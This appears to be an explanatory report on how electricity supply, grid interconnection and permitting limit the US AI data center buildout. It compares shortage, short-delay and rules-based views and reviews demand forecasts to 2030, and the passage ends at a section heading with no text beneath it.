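# How energy policy and permitting set the pace of the AI buildout

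## How AI data centers get electricity and who must approve it

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. The largest use as much electricity as a city. In the United States, most of that electricity comes from the local utility over the grid, and a company that wants a new supply needs approval from the utility, a regional grid operator, state and sometimes federal regulators, and usually a county. US electricity demand had hardly grown for two decades when the AI buildout began (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so these bodies had little recent practice in serving large new customers quickly.

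### Power, energy and the peak hour

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. Engineers measure a large site's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A campus that draws 1 GW constantly for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all US data centers, for AI and everything else, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of about 22 GW.

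A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at once. Its average output is lower. A 1 GW solar farm, for example, produces nothing at night and might average a quarter of its capacity over a year. Data centers likewise draw less power on average than their grid connections allow. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of the connection's capacity, because operators keep duplicate equipment and leave room for maintenance, though they warn that this figure is poorly documented. On that assumption, data centers had about 44 GW of connections in 2024 for an average draw of 22 GW. A forecast in gigawatts may therefore refer to average draw, peak draw or the size of the connection a developer has requested, and these can differ by a factor of two.

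Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so planners size the system for the hours of highest demand. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) explains that for most hours of the year, the US system has enough plants and lines to take on new load, meaning anything that draws power. Capacity can run short on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. A utility reviewing a new customer checks whether it can serve that customer at those times. If it can't, the customer waits for new equipment. Planners therefore value firm power, which a customer can count on at any hour, including when demand is highest.

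Most customers get firm service by default. According to *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a utility providing firm service works out how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity it needs to meet the customer's expected demand in all hours, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost to the new customer or to all customers. A flexible load, which agrees to draw less power during the few hours when the grid is most strained, might not have to wait for all of that construction. Large loads, meaning single sites that draw tens of megawatts or more, have mostly lacked the choice between firm and interruptible connections that power plants have long had.

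### What uses the power inside a site

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates a frontier site's peak power from the power its chips draw. For every watt the chips draw, the rest of the server (ordinary processors, storage, the links between chips) draws another 0.53 watts. Network switches and management computers outside the servers add 14% to that subtotal. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment add 40% to the resulting total. Together, these factors (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) mean the site needs about 2.44 watts for each watt the chips draw. On a campus that draws 1 GW at its peak, the chips take about 410 MW, the rest of the servers 215 MW, the switches and other computing equipment 90 MW, and cooling, lighting and losses 285 MW.

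Cooling takes a smaller share of a data center's electricity over a whole year than it does at the peak. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the ratio of all the electricity a site draws to what its computing equipment draws. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4, while Smith and colleagues model an annual average of 1.145 for AI sites, which leaves only about 13% of the energy for cooling and losses. Different assumptions may explain part of the gap, but the first figure is also a peak and the second an average, and the grid connection has to cover the peak. Lawson and colleagues put cooling's share at 40% for data centers in general. That looks high even for this broader group, since Smith and colleagues attribute 31% of US data center electricity in 2024 to cooling, power losses and other building systems combined.

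Companies use the chips for training, experiments and deployment. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Experiments are the smaller runs and failed runs that researchers do beforehand. Deployment, also called inference, means running finished models for users. Training keeps its servers busy around the clock, and Smith and colleagues assume that they run at 80% of their maximum on average. Demand for deployment rises and falls with users' habits, so a company needs enough servers for its busiest hour, and many of them sit idle the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues assume that the average utilization of these servers will reach only 20% by 2030. They base this figure on the opinion of industry experts and have no measurements to check it against. An idle server still draws power, perhaps a fifth of its rated maximum.

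Deployment already uses more electricity than training. Smith and colleagues estimate that training accounted for about 35% of the power draw of AI servers in 2024, and they expect its share to fall to roughly 20% by 2030. The companies that build the most capable models divide their computing differently. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing about evenly between deployment and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs.

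### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated maximum power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The result is an upper limit for those chips, because it assumes they all run at full power at once and includes delivered chips that, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, may not yet be installed. Sales have continued to grow since. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put AI's worldwide power use at "tens of gigawatts".

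Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States. If power demand is proportional to computing power, the US share of the 30 GW is about 22 GW. This matches the earlier figure for 2024 only by coincidence. That figure was the average draw of all data centers, while this one is the maximum draw of AI equipment alone a year later.

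The largest AI data centers have now reached about a gigawatt of power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and losses add another 20 to 40% at the peak. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

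### A 1 GW campus from site to switch-on

A company that wants to build a campus of this size in Virginia has three ways to get electricity. It can buy from the local utility, as most data centers do. It can sign a contract with a particular power plant, but it still needs a grid connection, because the plant delivers its output to the grid and the campus draws from the grid. Or it can build on-site power, meaning generation at the data center itself, and rely on the grid less or not at all. Suppose the company chooses the utility.

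The county must approve the use of the land for a data center under its zoning rules. It does not have to do so just because a utility is ready to supply the site with electricity.

The company also requests interconnection, which is the process of studies, contracts and construction that connects a power plant or a large load to the grid. A gigawatt is too much for local distribution wires, so the campus will connect to high-voltage transmission lines. According to RMI, an energy research group, the company and its local utility normally apply together to the owner of those lines, which leads the process in consultation with the grid operator. Grid operators run the transmission system and power market for a region. Virginia's is PJM, which serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

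The application then passes through the stages listed in *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*: an initial screening, a system impact study, a facilities study, a signed agreement, construction and commissioning. In the impact study, engineers add the data center to a computer model of the grid and look for lines that would overload and places where voltage would drop too low. The facilities study designs the equipment needed to fix those problems and estimates its cost. AI data centers raise another concern because thousands of chips can increase or decrease their power draw at the same time. In *From Grid to Chip*, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) cite events in which large loads disconnected during a disturbance and caused substantial swings in the grid's frequency and voltage.

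According to ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, utilities used to handle all requests from electricity users to connect to the grid, whatever their size. Grid operators handled requests to connect power plants. A gigawatt campus affects a whole region, so utilities and grid operators now have to share data and models they once kept separate.

Under federal law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Its authority does not cover retail sales, local distribution or the siting of equipment, apart from a conditional power over certain interstate lines, as JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* explains. A campus that buys power at retail but connects to interstate transmission therefore falls partly within FERC's authority and partly outside it, a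 problem that FERC took up in its 2026 proceeding on large loads. Texas is an exception because FERC's authority over wholesale power does not extend to most of the state's main grid. That grid, operated by ERCOT, exchanges no power with neighboring states across most of its territory.

If the studies show that the Virginia campus needs a new substation and a new line, the transmission owner builds them. In Virginia, as in most states, the state utility commission approves the route of a major line. The commission also approves the retail rates through which customers pay for the substation and line, while FERC sets the rates for transmission. If the route crosses federal land, the agency that manages the land must consent. That decision usually falls under the 1969 National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before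 they approve it.

The region may also need more generation. In Virginia, the utility is responsible for finding it. Kahrl and Frick describe its options: build a plant, sign a long-term contract or buy capacity in PJM's market. In some states, a large customer can buy power at wholesale instead, but must then secure its own supply. Any new plant that feeds the grid also needs an interconnection, under rules that FERC has set since 2003. It waits in the interconnection queue, the list of projects in line for studies and contracts. Speculative proposals add to the backlog. States decide where most power plants can be built. A reactor also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a plant on federal land needs approval from an agency such as the Bureau of Land Management.

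State agencies issue most air and water permits, applying the federal Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act under delegated authority. These rules can apply to the data center campus as well as to any new power plant, because data centers keep backup generators for grid outages.

| Step | Who decides | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load request and studies | Transmission owner, with the utility and grid operator | 6–18 months | American Transmission Company, in Kahrl and Frick |
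| Construction that includes a line extension | Transmission owner builds; state commission approves major lines | 18–60 months | American Transmission Company, in Kahrl and Frick |
| Construction of a gas plant | State, for the site; grid operator, for the connection | 1–3 years | Lawson and colleagues |
| Air permit for a major new source | Usually the state environmental agency | Up to 1 year from a complete application | Clean Air Act |
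| Construction of the data center | County or city, for zoning and building permits | 18–36 months | Song and colleagues |

Zoning hearings and state commission cases follow local rules, and the time for an NRC license depends on the reactor, so none of the three has a single typical duration.

Many of these steps can happen at the same time. The company can seek zoning, apply for air permits and start on its foundations while the utility is still studying the request. The time to power, meaning the time from choosing a site to having electricity there, therefore depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. For a campus that needs a new line, that chain is likely to be the load study followed by construction. American Transmission Company's ranges add up to between 2 and 6½ years. They describe one line owner in the upper Midwest, but the lead times that Song and colleagues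 collect for whole projects cover nearly the same span, with 2.5 years in Dallas, 5 in Atlanta and 7 in Virginia. Song and colleagues also quote 5 to 10 years for grid work in general, which fits Amsterdam and Tokyo, at ten years each, much better than it fits Texas.

Paperwork is only part of the wait for a grid connection. Kahrl and Frick find that construction is often the slowest phase, and manufacturers of power cables and large transformers took about twice as long to deliver in 2024 as in 2021. Meanwhile, the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Song and colleagues report that some developers have finished a data center and then found that they could not connect it.

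## Three views of how far electricity will slow AI

All sides agree that data centers can wait years for power, but they disagree about how much the wait will slow AI. On the shortage view, a lack of electricity will hold AI back for years. On the short-delay view, power problems will raise costs and add months. On the rules view, the United States has enough electricity or could soon add enough, and the obstacles are connection rules and permits. Some people hold more than one of these views. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, forecasts a shortage and blames much of it on permits.

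### The shortage view

AI models have become more capable as companies have trained them with more computation. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) says that public data and the company's own research show this pattern continuing. More computation takes more chips, which use more electricity. If data centers go up faster than the power plants and lines needed to supply them, electricity will eventually limit how much computing companies can run, and so how capable their models become.

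Anthropic works backward from 2028, when it expects the US AI industry to need at least 50 GW. A gigawatt data center takes up to two years to build. A gas or geothermal plant takes at least that long once it has its permits, and developers need nearly every approval except the grid connection before they can start construction. A campus meant to run in 2028 therefore needed its approvals by 2026, but many approvals take two years or more on average, and new power plants typically wait four to six years to connect to the grid. Opponents of the shortage view also accept the construction times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for a large new data center and one to three for a very large one.

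Anthropic treats a shortage as avoidable and says the executive branch could speed up approvals under existing law. The largest sites have so far roughly kept to its schedule, in which a single training run uses a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. The biggest site now has about 1 GW of computing equipment. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 2 GW during 2027 and 5 GW in the second half of 2028. But these sites have the best access to power, so a nationwide shortage would probably show up elsewhere first.

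The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states the view more strongly. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Part of the evidence is that developers put a fast connection ahead of cheap power or land. CSIS also says that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own.

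The nameplate capacity of US power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. But much of the growth came from wind and solar, which replaced coal plants, and planners count on much less of their capacity when demand peaks. PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid operator, credits a coal plant with 84% of its nameplate capacity, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country, a method it admits is rough, and found that the capacity available at the peak had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. It concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region.

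A later paper, CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, turns the argument into the rule of thumb that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency with which companies use it. The paper concludes that power supply, "not silicon", now sets the upper limit on new computing. But the rule also implies that computing can grow on a fixed power supply as companies replace old chips with more efficient ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, while the power that companies use to train frontier models has been doubling every year. Together, those rates increase training computation 2.8-fold a year, doubling it about every eight months. If power stopped growing, efficiency gains alone would double it about every two years, so AI would slow severely but not stop.

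Company heads have made similar statements. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, predicted that the supply of power would limit all future data centers. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that the abundance of energy will limit the abundance of AI. All three remarks appear in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), a magazine article that itself rejects the shortage view. They fit the other views nearly as well, since none of the three executives says what causes the limit or how long it will last. Huang was still watching the problem closely in September 2026, when he said that Nvidia tracked "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, as reported in The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. (A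 shell is a data center building without its equipment.)

News from 2026 gives the shortage view some support. Munis (2026) reported in *A bend in the trajectory* that data center development had run into problems as the grid approached its limits. The International Energy Agency (IEA) takes a middle position in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It thinks bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but it includes chip manufacturing among those bottlenecks and sees room for faster growth after 2030.

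Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the argument in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about a race to build human-level AI. One of its charts compares the slow growth of US electricity supply with the rapid growth of China's.

### The short-delay view

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) reproduces that chart but argues that US electricity supply stayed flat because demand did. If demand had outgrown supply, the price should have risen, but after inflation it has hardly changed in twenty years.

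This is good evidence that the country was not short of power before the AI boom. It is weaker evidence of how quickly the industry can respond now, and by the same price test, power has begun to look scarce in some places. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centers.

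Epoch AI's next premise is that the chips in a current frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as the power. At that ratio, tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by about 18%. A company that has already decided to buy the chips will probably pay the extra to run them.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centers, reached a similar result in a March 2026 interview. He estimated that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of running an Nvidia Hopper chip from $1.40 to $1.50, or 7%. In a later interview, he said that leading AI companies were earning $30–40 million a year from each megawatt of computing, which might cost $10–15 million a year to rent. If expensive power added 18% to that rent, each megawatt would cost about $2–3 million more a year. A company that waited a year for cheaper power would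 give up more than ten times that amount in revenue.

So companies are almost certainly willing to pay, but it is less clear how much that helps. One company can outbid another for a turbine, but the total supply grows only when manufacturers expand, and money does even less to speed up a state hearing.

Epoch AI also adds up the power that could be available by 2030. It checks whether this could meet a demand of about 100 GW from US AI data centers, about 10% of the country's peak capacity. To meet that demand, the US power supply would have to grow 2–3% a year, a rate it last reached in the 1980s.

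| Source | Epoch AI's estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Over 100 GW of new US capacity by 2030, about 80 GW of it reliable at the peak | Other customers want it too |
| Solar | 200 GW of new capacity over five years, worth perhaps 40 GW to data centers | No output at night; slow grid connections |
| Flexible load | 76 GW if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25% | Nobody has tried it on this scale |
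| Geothermal | Hundreds of megawatts by 2028 and perhaps 40 GW by 2035 | Mostly too late for 2030 |

Gas, solar and flexible load come to 196 GW, nearly twice the roughly 100 GW that AI would need. But 76 GW of this is existing capacity that data centers could use only if they agreed to cut back at the peak. Gas and solar alone come to 120 GW, or 106 GW if solar is counted at PJM's rating of 13%. To rely on these alone, AI companies would have to buy nearly all of the new capacity, and Epoch AI says it doesn't know what share they will get. If they got half of the 120 GW, flexible load would have to supply the other 40 GW, more than half of its theoretical maximum. The case for a short delay therefore depends heavily on either flexible load or AI companies outbidding everyone else for new plants.

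Epoch AI worries that the flexible-load estimate is too optimistic and notes that technology companies opposed a PJM plan of this kind. It also concedes that a solar farm connecting in the usual way could wait five to seven years, and that by 2030 a single training run might need 4–16 GW, perhaps all in one place. Epoch AI still judges that power will add "months — but not years" to construction times, though it does not calculate this from the tally.

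None of the four researchers appears to have revised the conclusion since. One of them, Josh You, wrote in April 2026 that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction but probably wouldn't derail it. In a July overview, Ostrovsky wrote that US supply would "probably" keep up with AI, but acknowledged that grid connections had already held AI companies back and that utilities might fall behind, causing power shortages.

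Patel is more confident. He expects several on-site technologies, from ship engines to fuel cells, to supply tens of gigawatts each by the end of the decade, and hundreds in total. But he calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple.

His colleagues have the best recent evidence for the short-delay view. In April 2026, several news outlets reported that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, answered that the failing projects were mostly announcements with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect. Over six months, their forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites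 that other companies build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it benefits if people trust it. A steady forecast for 2026 is also limited evidence about the effects of a power shortage, because projects that close to completion had mostly arranged their power already. A shortage would hit projects due in 2028 and later.

### The rules view

Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck for AI but denies that the country is short of energy. Outside peak hours, much of the grid is idle. In Texas in 2024, 42% of capacity went unused half the time.

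Works in Progress also expects developers to build what is missing, if they can connect it to the grid. Private companies are behind 88% of the large power projects now in development, and they respond to prices. As solar farms multiplied in Texas, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of the day's highest price in 2020 to 39% in 2025. That made it profitable to store midday power and sell it later, and by October 2025 developers had added 8.6 GW of batteries to a grid that had almost none in 2020. On this view, policymakers can leave the choice between gas, solar and nuclear to the market.

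However, a developer cannot pay more to connect faster. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Grid operators take requests in the order they arrive, so valuable projects wait behind speculative ones. According to Works in Progress, suppliers in PJM paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. It calculates that they would have paid 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had been in its queue for five years or more.

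CSIS counts the capacity available at the peak and finds none to spare, while Works in Progress counts the other hours and finds a lot of idle capacity, so both can be right. A data center that needs firm power at every hour requires new plants, but one that stops drawing from the grid for a few hours at a time can use existing plants. Works in Progress calls this a trilemma: a data center can be large, connect quickly or have firm service, but it can't have all three. It proposes that large data centers connect before the grid upgrades are finished and switch to batteries or backup generators at the peak. It would also auction places in a faster queue for power plants.

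The clearest example of rules holding up a well-funded project is in New Mexico, where the developer STACK is building a campus for Oracle. The companies planned to run the site on its own gas turbines so they wouldn't have to wait for the grid. State officials doubted that the turbines could stay under the pollution limits in the application, and in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells. But the fuel cells need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, while Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. If they are right, permits will have delayed this project by about two years, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of months. They add that opposition rarely slows a well-funded project that is already underway.

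Rules explain less at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but according to The Information, the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were built, which would take several years. The problem is delivering power, as the rules view predicts. But Texas already connects power plants faster than any other US grid, and reforming the connection queue would not provide the transmission lines the campus needs to expand.

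Works in Progress also reports facts that suggest a shortage. The Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM could not buy all the future capacity it wanted. Better queues might have prevented this, as holders of the rules view can reply, but a plant that nobody has started building because it had no connection will still take years to build once it gets one. Works in Progress says that faster connections for power plants would come too late if AI is a race, and that cutting other customers' demand would free up capacity sooner.

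### The facts in dispute

All three camps cite xAI's Memphis data center. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. CSIS sees the high price xAI paid for this power as a sign of how scarce electricity has become. Epoch AI sees evidence that a determined company can get around the problem. Works in Progress treats the turbines as a temporary substitute for a grid connection that should have come sooner. More cases like Memphis won't settle the argument, but answers to some broader questions might.

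The camps disagree less about demand than they appear to. Anthropic's figure of 50 GW in 2028 and Epoch AI's figure of 100 GW in 2030 could fit the same growth curve. The size of any power shortfall depends more on how much of the new supply AI companies can get, unless demand turns out far higher. Epoch AI mentions estimates of around 250 GW for 2030, which is more than all the new supply it counts.

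How quickly gas plants can be built depends heavily on the equipment. Epoch AI expects small gas turbines to take 18–24 months from order to operation. CSIS, referring to large, efficient plants, thought in 2025 that a new order was unlikely to produce power before 2030. If small turbines remain available in quantity, the shortage view is much weaker.

Whether rules can change in time depends partly on who has to agree. Anthropic wants the president to use existing powers over federal land, environmental reviews and some transmission lines. Works in Progress wants changes that would require grid operators and their regulators to act, and data center companies to accept less than firm service. A reform adopted in 2027 will do little for a campus due in 2028 if the campus also needs a new transmission line.

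Companies might avoid much of this by leaving the grid. Patel expects on-site power to supply about half of the capacity that data centers add near the end of the decade, even though it almost always costs more. Works in Progress describes on-site power as a stopgap because the grid is cheaper on average and more reliable. New Mexico shows that on-site plants need permits and fuel too.

Finally, a power shortage would affect some uses of AI more than others. Anthropic thinks training is harder to supply with power than deployment, because training needs gigawatts in one place while deployment can use many smaller sites. Epoch AI says companies could divide a training run among sites. Its researchers have sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, though they expect developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Companies can also choose which work to cut. Patel believes the leading companies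 are already giving a growing share of their new computing to research and training, though he admits most people expect the opposite. If he is right, customers would feel a shortage before researchers did, through higher prices and tighter limits on use.

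## How large the US power shortfall could be by 2030

A power shortfall is the gap between the electricity data centers will need by a given date and what power plants and lines can deliver to them. To estimate it, an analyst forecasts how much power the data centers in a region will draw in the hour of highest demand, then subtracts the supply available to them in that hour. Supply from another region counts only if a line can carry it, and an estimate for 2030 excludes plants that open later.

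Modest changes in the assumptions can remove most of a shortfall. Suppose developers in one region have asked for 10 GW of connections by 2028, and other companies plan 2 GW of gas plants and 5 GW of solar farms there. Counted in full, those plants would leave a shortfall of 3 GW. But perhaps only half of the data centers will open on time, and those will draw 70% of what their connections allow, or 3.5 GW. At PJM's rating for solar, planners would count the 5 GW of panels as 0.65 GW. If the gas still counts in full, the shortfall is 0.85 GW, but it rises to 2.85 GW if the gas plants open a year late.

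Most published estimates cover only the demand half of this subtraction.

### Forecasts of demand

Forecasters start either from the chips manufacturers expect to sell or from the data centers developers plan to build. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from chips. They multiply the expected number of each type of server by its average power draw, then add cooling and other overhead.

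*Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, sorts data center projects by stage and assumes that some share of the projects at each stage will be running by 2030. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) also starts from individual sites, using their schedules and discounting for delay.

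Some older estimates still circulate. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, covers only AI data centers. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* converts investment trends into chips and then into power. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* gives the US figure from the IEA's 2025 report. The IEA's 2026 edition projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 and close to its earlier projection.

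The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, forecasts total US electricity use. Morgan Stanley estimates the shortfall itself, and *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that estimate.

| Source and date | Method | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Chip and server shipments | All US data centers, without cryptocurrency mining | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843), or 74 GW on average |
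| Blanford and colleagues, 2026 | Projects, by stage | All US data centers and cryptocurrency mining | 380–790 TWh in 2030, or 43–90 GW on average |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | Site schedules, discounted for delay | All US data centers | 66 GW in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026, in Bryant | Power for expected chip sales, minus available power | US data center developers | Shortfall of about a third through 2028 |
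| NERC, 2025 edition, in Smith and colleagues | Forecast for the whole grid | All US electricity use | About 5,500 TWh in 2030 |
| Older: EPRI with Epoch AI, August 2025 | Chip deliveries, capital spending, data center growth | US AI data centers | More than 50 GW in 2030 |
| Older: IEA, 2025, in Mytton | Equipment model like Berkeley Lab's | All US data centers | 426 TWh in 2030, or 49 GW on average |
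| Older: Anthropic, 2025 | Expected growth in AI computing | US AI industry | At least 50 GW in 2028 |
| Older: CSIS | Investment trends | US generative AI, fastest case | 84 GW in 2030 |

Part of the spread comes from whether an estimate measures average draw or capacity, and from how much of that capacity it assumes data centers will use. Smith and colleagues' 74 GW is an average draw, which they calculate would require 148 GW of grid connections at 50% use. Goldman Sachs gets its 66 GW by assuming that data centers will use 70% of 95 GW of capacity. At 50% use, the same data centers would draw 48 GW. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that the giant projects it tracks would consume about 530 TWh a year at 50% use and 850 TWh at 80%.

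Even current data center demand is uncertain. S&P Global (2026) expects data centers in Texas to need 13.5 GW this year, while *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) starts its model of the Texas market at 8 GW.

Forecasts based on chips have a large advantage because each chip can be installed in only one place, whereas a developer can request power for the same data center in five. Smith and colleagues use a market forecast of AI chip shipments growing from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. This forecast sets only a rough ceiling on power demand, because companies order chips just six months to two years ahead. Recent forecasts of 2030 shipments are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, partly because analysts changed what they count as one unit, while revenue forecasts have risen.

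Smith and colleagues also don't account for limits on grid power. Their 649 TWh is therefore what the chips would use if every data center could connect. This makes it a suitable starting point for estimating a shortfall, but a poor prediction of actual use.

How companies run their chips affects power demand almost as much as how many they buy. If idle servers draw 30% of their rated power instead of 20%, and servers that run finished models are also busier, demand in 2030 rises to 782 TWh with the same number of chips. If companies retire chips after four years instead of five, demand falls to 590 TWh.

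Better hardware reduces the power needed for each computation, but total demand falls only if companies don't use the savings for more computing. Mytton doubts the highest forecasts because efficiency has historically improved more than expected. But he also points out that the largest gains of the 2010s came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms, and AI companies already use efficient buildings. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) predicts that AI work will grow faster than efficiency improves in the near term.

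Forecasts have mostly risen. EPRI's 2026 projections are about 60% above its 2024 ones. The EPRI and Epoch AI estimate now looks too low. It put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, whereas Epoch AI's later count of chips sold implies a maximum of about 22 GW by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI, the 2030 figure also assumed that the United States would hold half of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI's customs data now suggest a share of 72%, which would put 72 GW of the forecast 100 GW worldwide in the United States.

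Forecasters disagree even more about demand from uses other than data centers. Smith and colleagues interpret NERC's forecast to mean that this demand will grow by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for only a third of all growth. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that total US demand will rise by nearly 2% a year, reaching roughly 4,600 TWh in 2030, about 900 TWh below NERC's figure. That difference is larger than Smith and colleagues' entire forecast for data centers. Some of it may be data center demand classified as other uses, if the utilities behind NERC's numbers counted more data centers than Berkeley Lab did.

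### Requests that will never become data centers

Utilities and grid operators plan partly from the connection requests they receive, which now far exceed any forecast. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted more than 500 GW of large loads waiting for connections in the United States in December 2025, and more than 1,000 GW by June 2026. The June figure is well above the 745 GW that CSIS gives for US peak demand in 2024. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. Other developers announce a campus before they have land, money or a customer.

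Forecasters discount these plans in different ways. EPRI's low scenario counts most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high scenario counts all of both groups and 30% of the projects in early planning. Goldman Sachs found that 72% of data centers due within a year had historically opened on time, but it now expects only about 60% to do so, and about half over two years. Uptime Institute expects developers to cancel or shrink 51% of the giant projects proposed between 2021 and 2024. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, consider only about 35% of planned sites feasible.

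In Texas, estimates of new demand depend heavily on how far requests for power are discounted. In April 2026, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large loads, and data centers accounted for over 87% of that, or about 357 GW. The Texas grid's record peak demand is 91 GW. The table shows how much demand data centers would add if developers built 10%, 30% or 50% of them and those drew 50% or 70% of the power they had requested.

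| Share built | New connections | Draw at 50% of the connection | Draw at 70% of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 GW | 18 GW | 25 GW |
| 30% | 107 GW | 54 GW | 75 GW |
| 50% | 178 GW | 89 GW | 125 GW |

At 10%, Texas would have to meet new demand equal to a fifth to just over a quarter of its record peak. At 50%, it would have to roughly double its grid or more than double it.

Several estimates, not all independent, are near the lower end. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the data center requests as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 46 GW, or 13%. In 2025, ERCOT forecast 33 GW of new demand from data centers and cryptocurrency mining by 2031. Crosier and colleagues, who use the same ERCOT data, assume 6 GW a year, or 36 GW over six years. But ERCOT also projects that peak demand could reach 175 GW by 2032, 84 GW above the record, which would require something close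 to the 30% row.

The size of the shortfall could depend largely on whether a few very large projects succeed. Most Texas campuses in Crosier and colleagues' data are smaller than 0.5 GW, but some exceed 2 GW, so two forecasters who agree on the share of projects that succeed could still disagree widely about the total gigawatts.

Goldman Sachs expects the Texas power market to tighten only slightly, because developers there have many power plants on the way, while ERCOT forecasts a shortage as early as the summer of 2028. Much of the difference probably comes from how many requests to connect to the grid each expects to turn into real demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests slowed once Texas began requiring proof of site control and a study fee of at least $100,000.

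### Subtracting the supply

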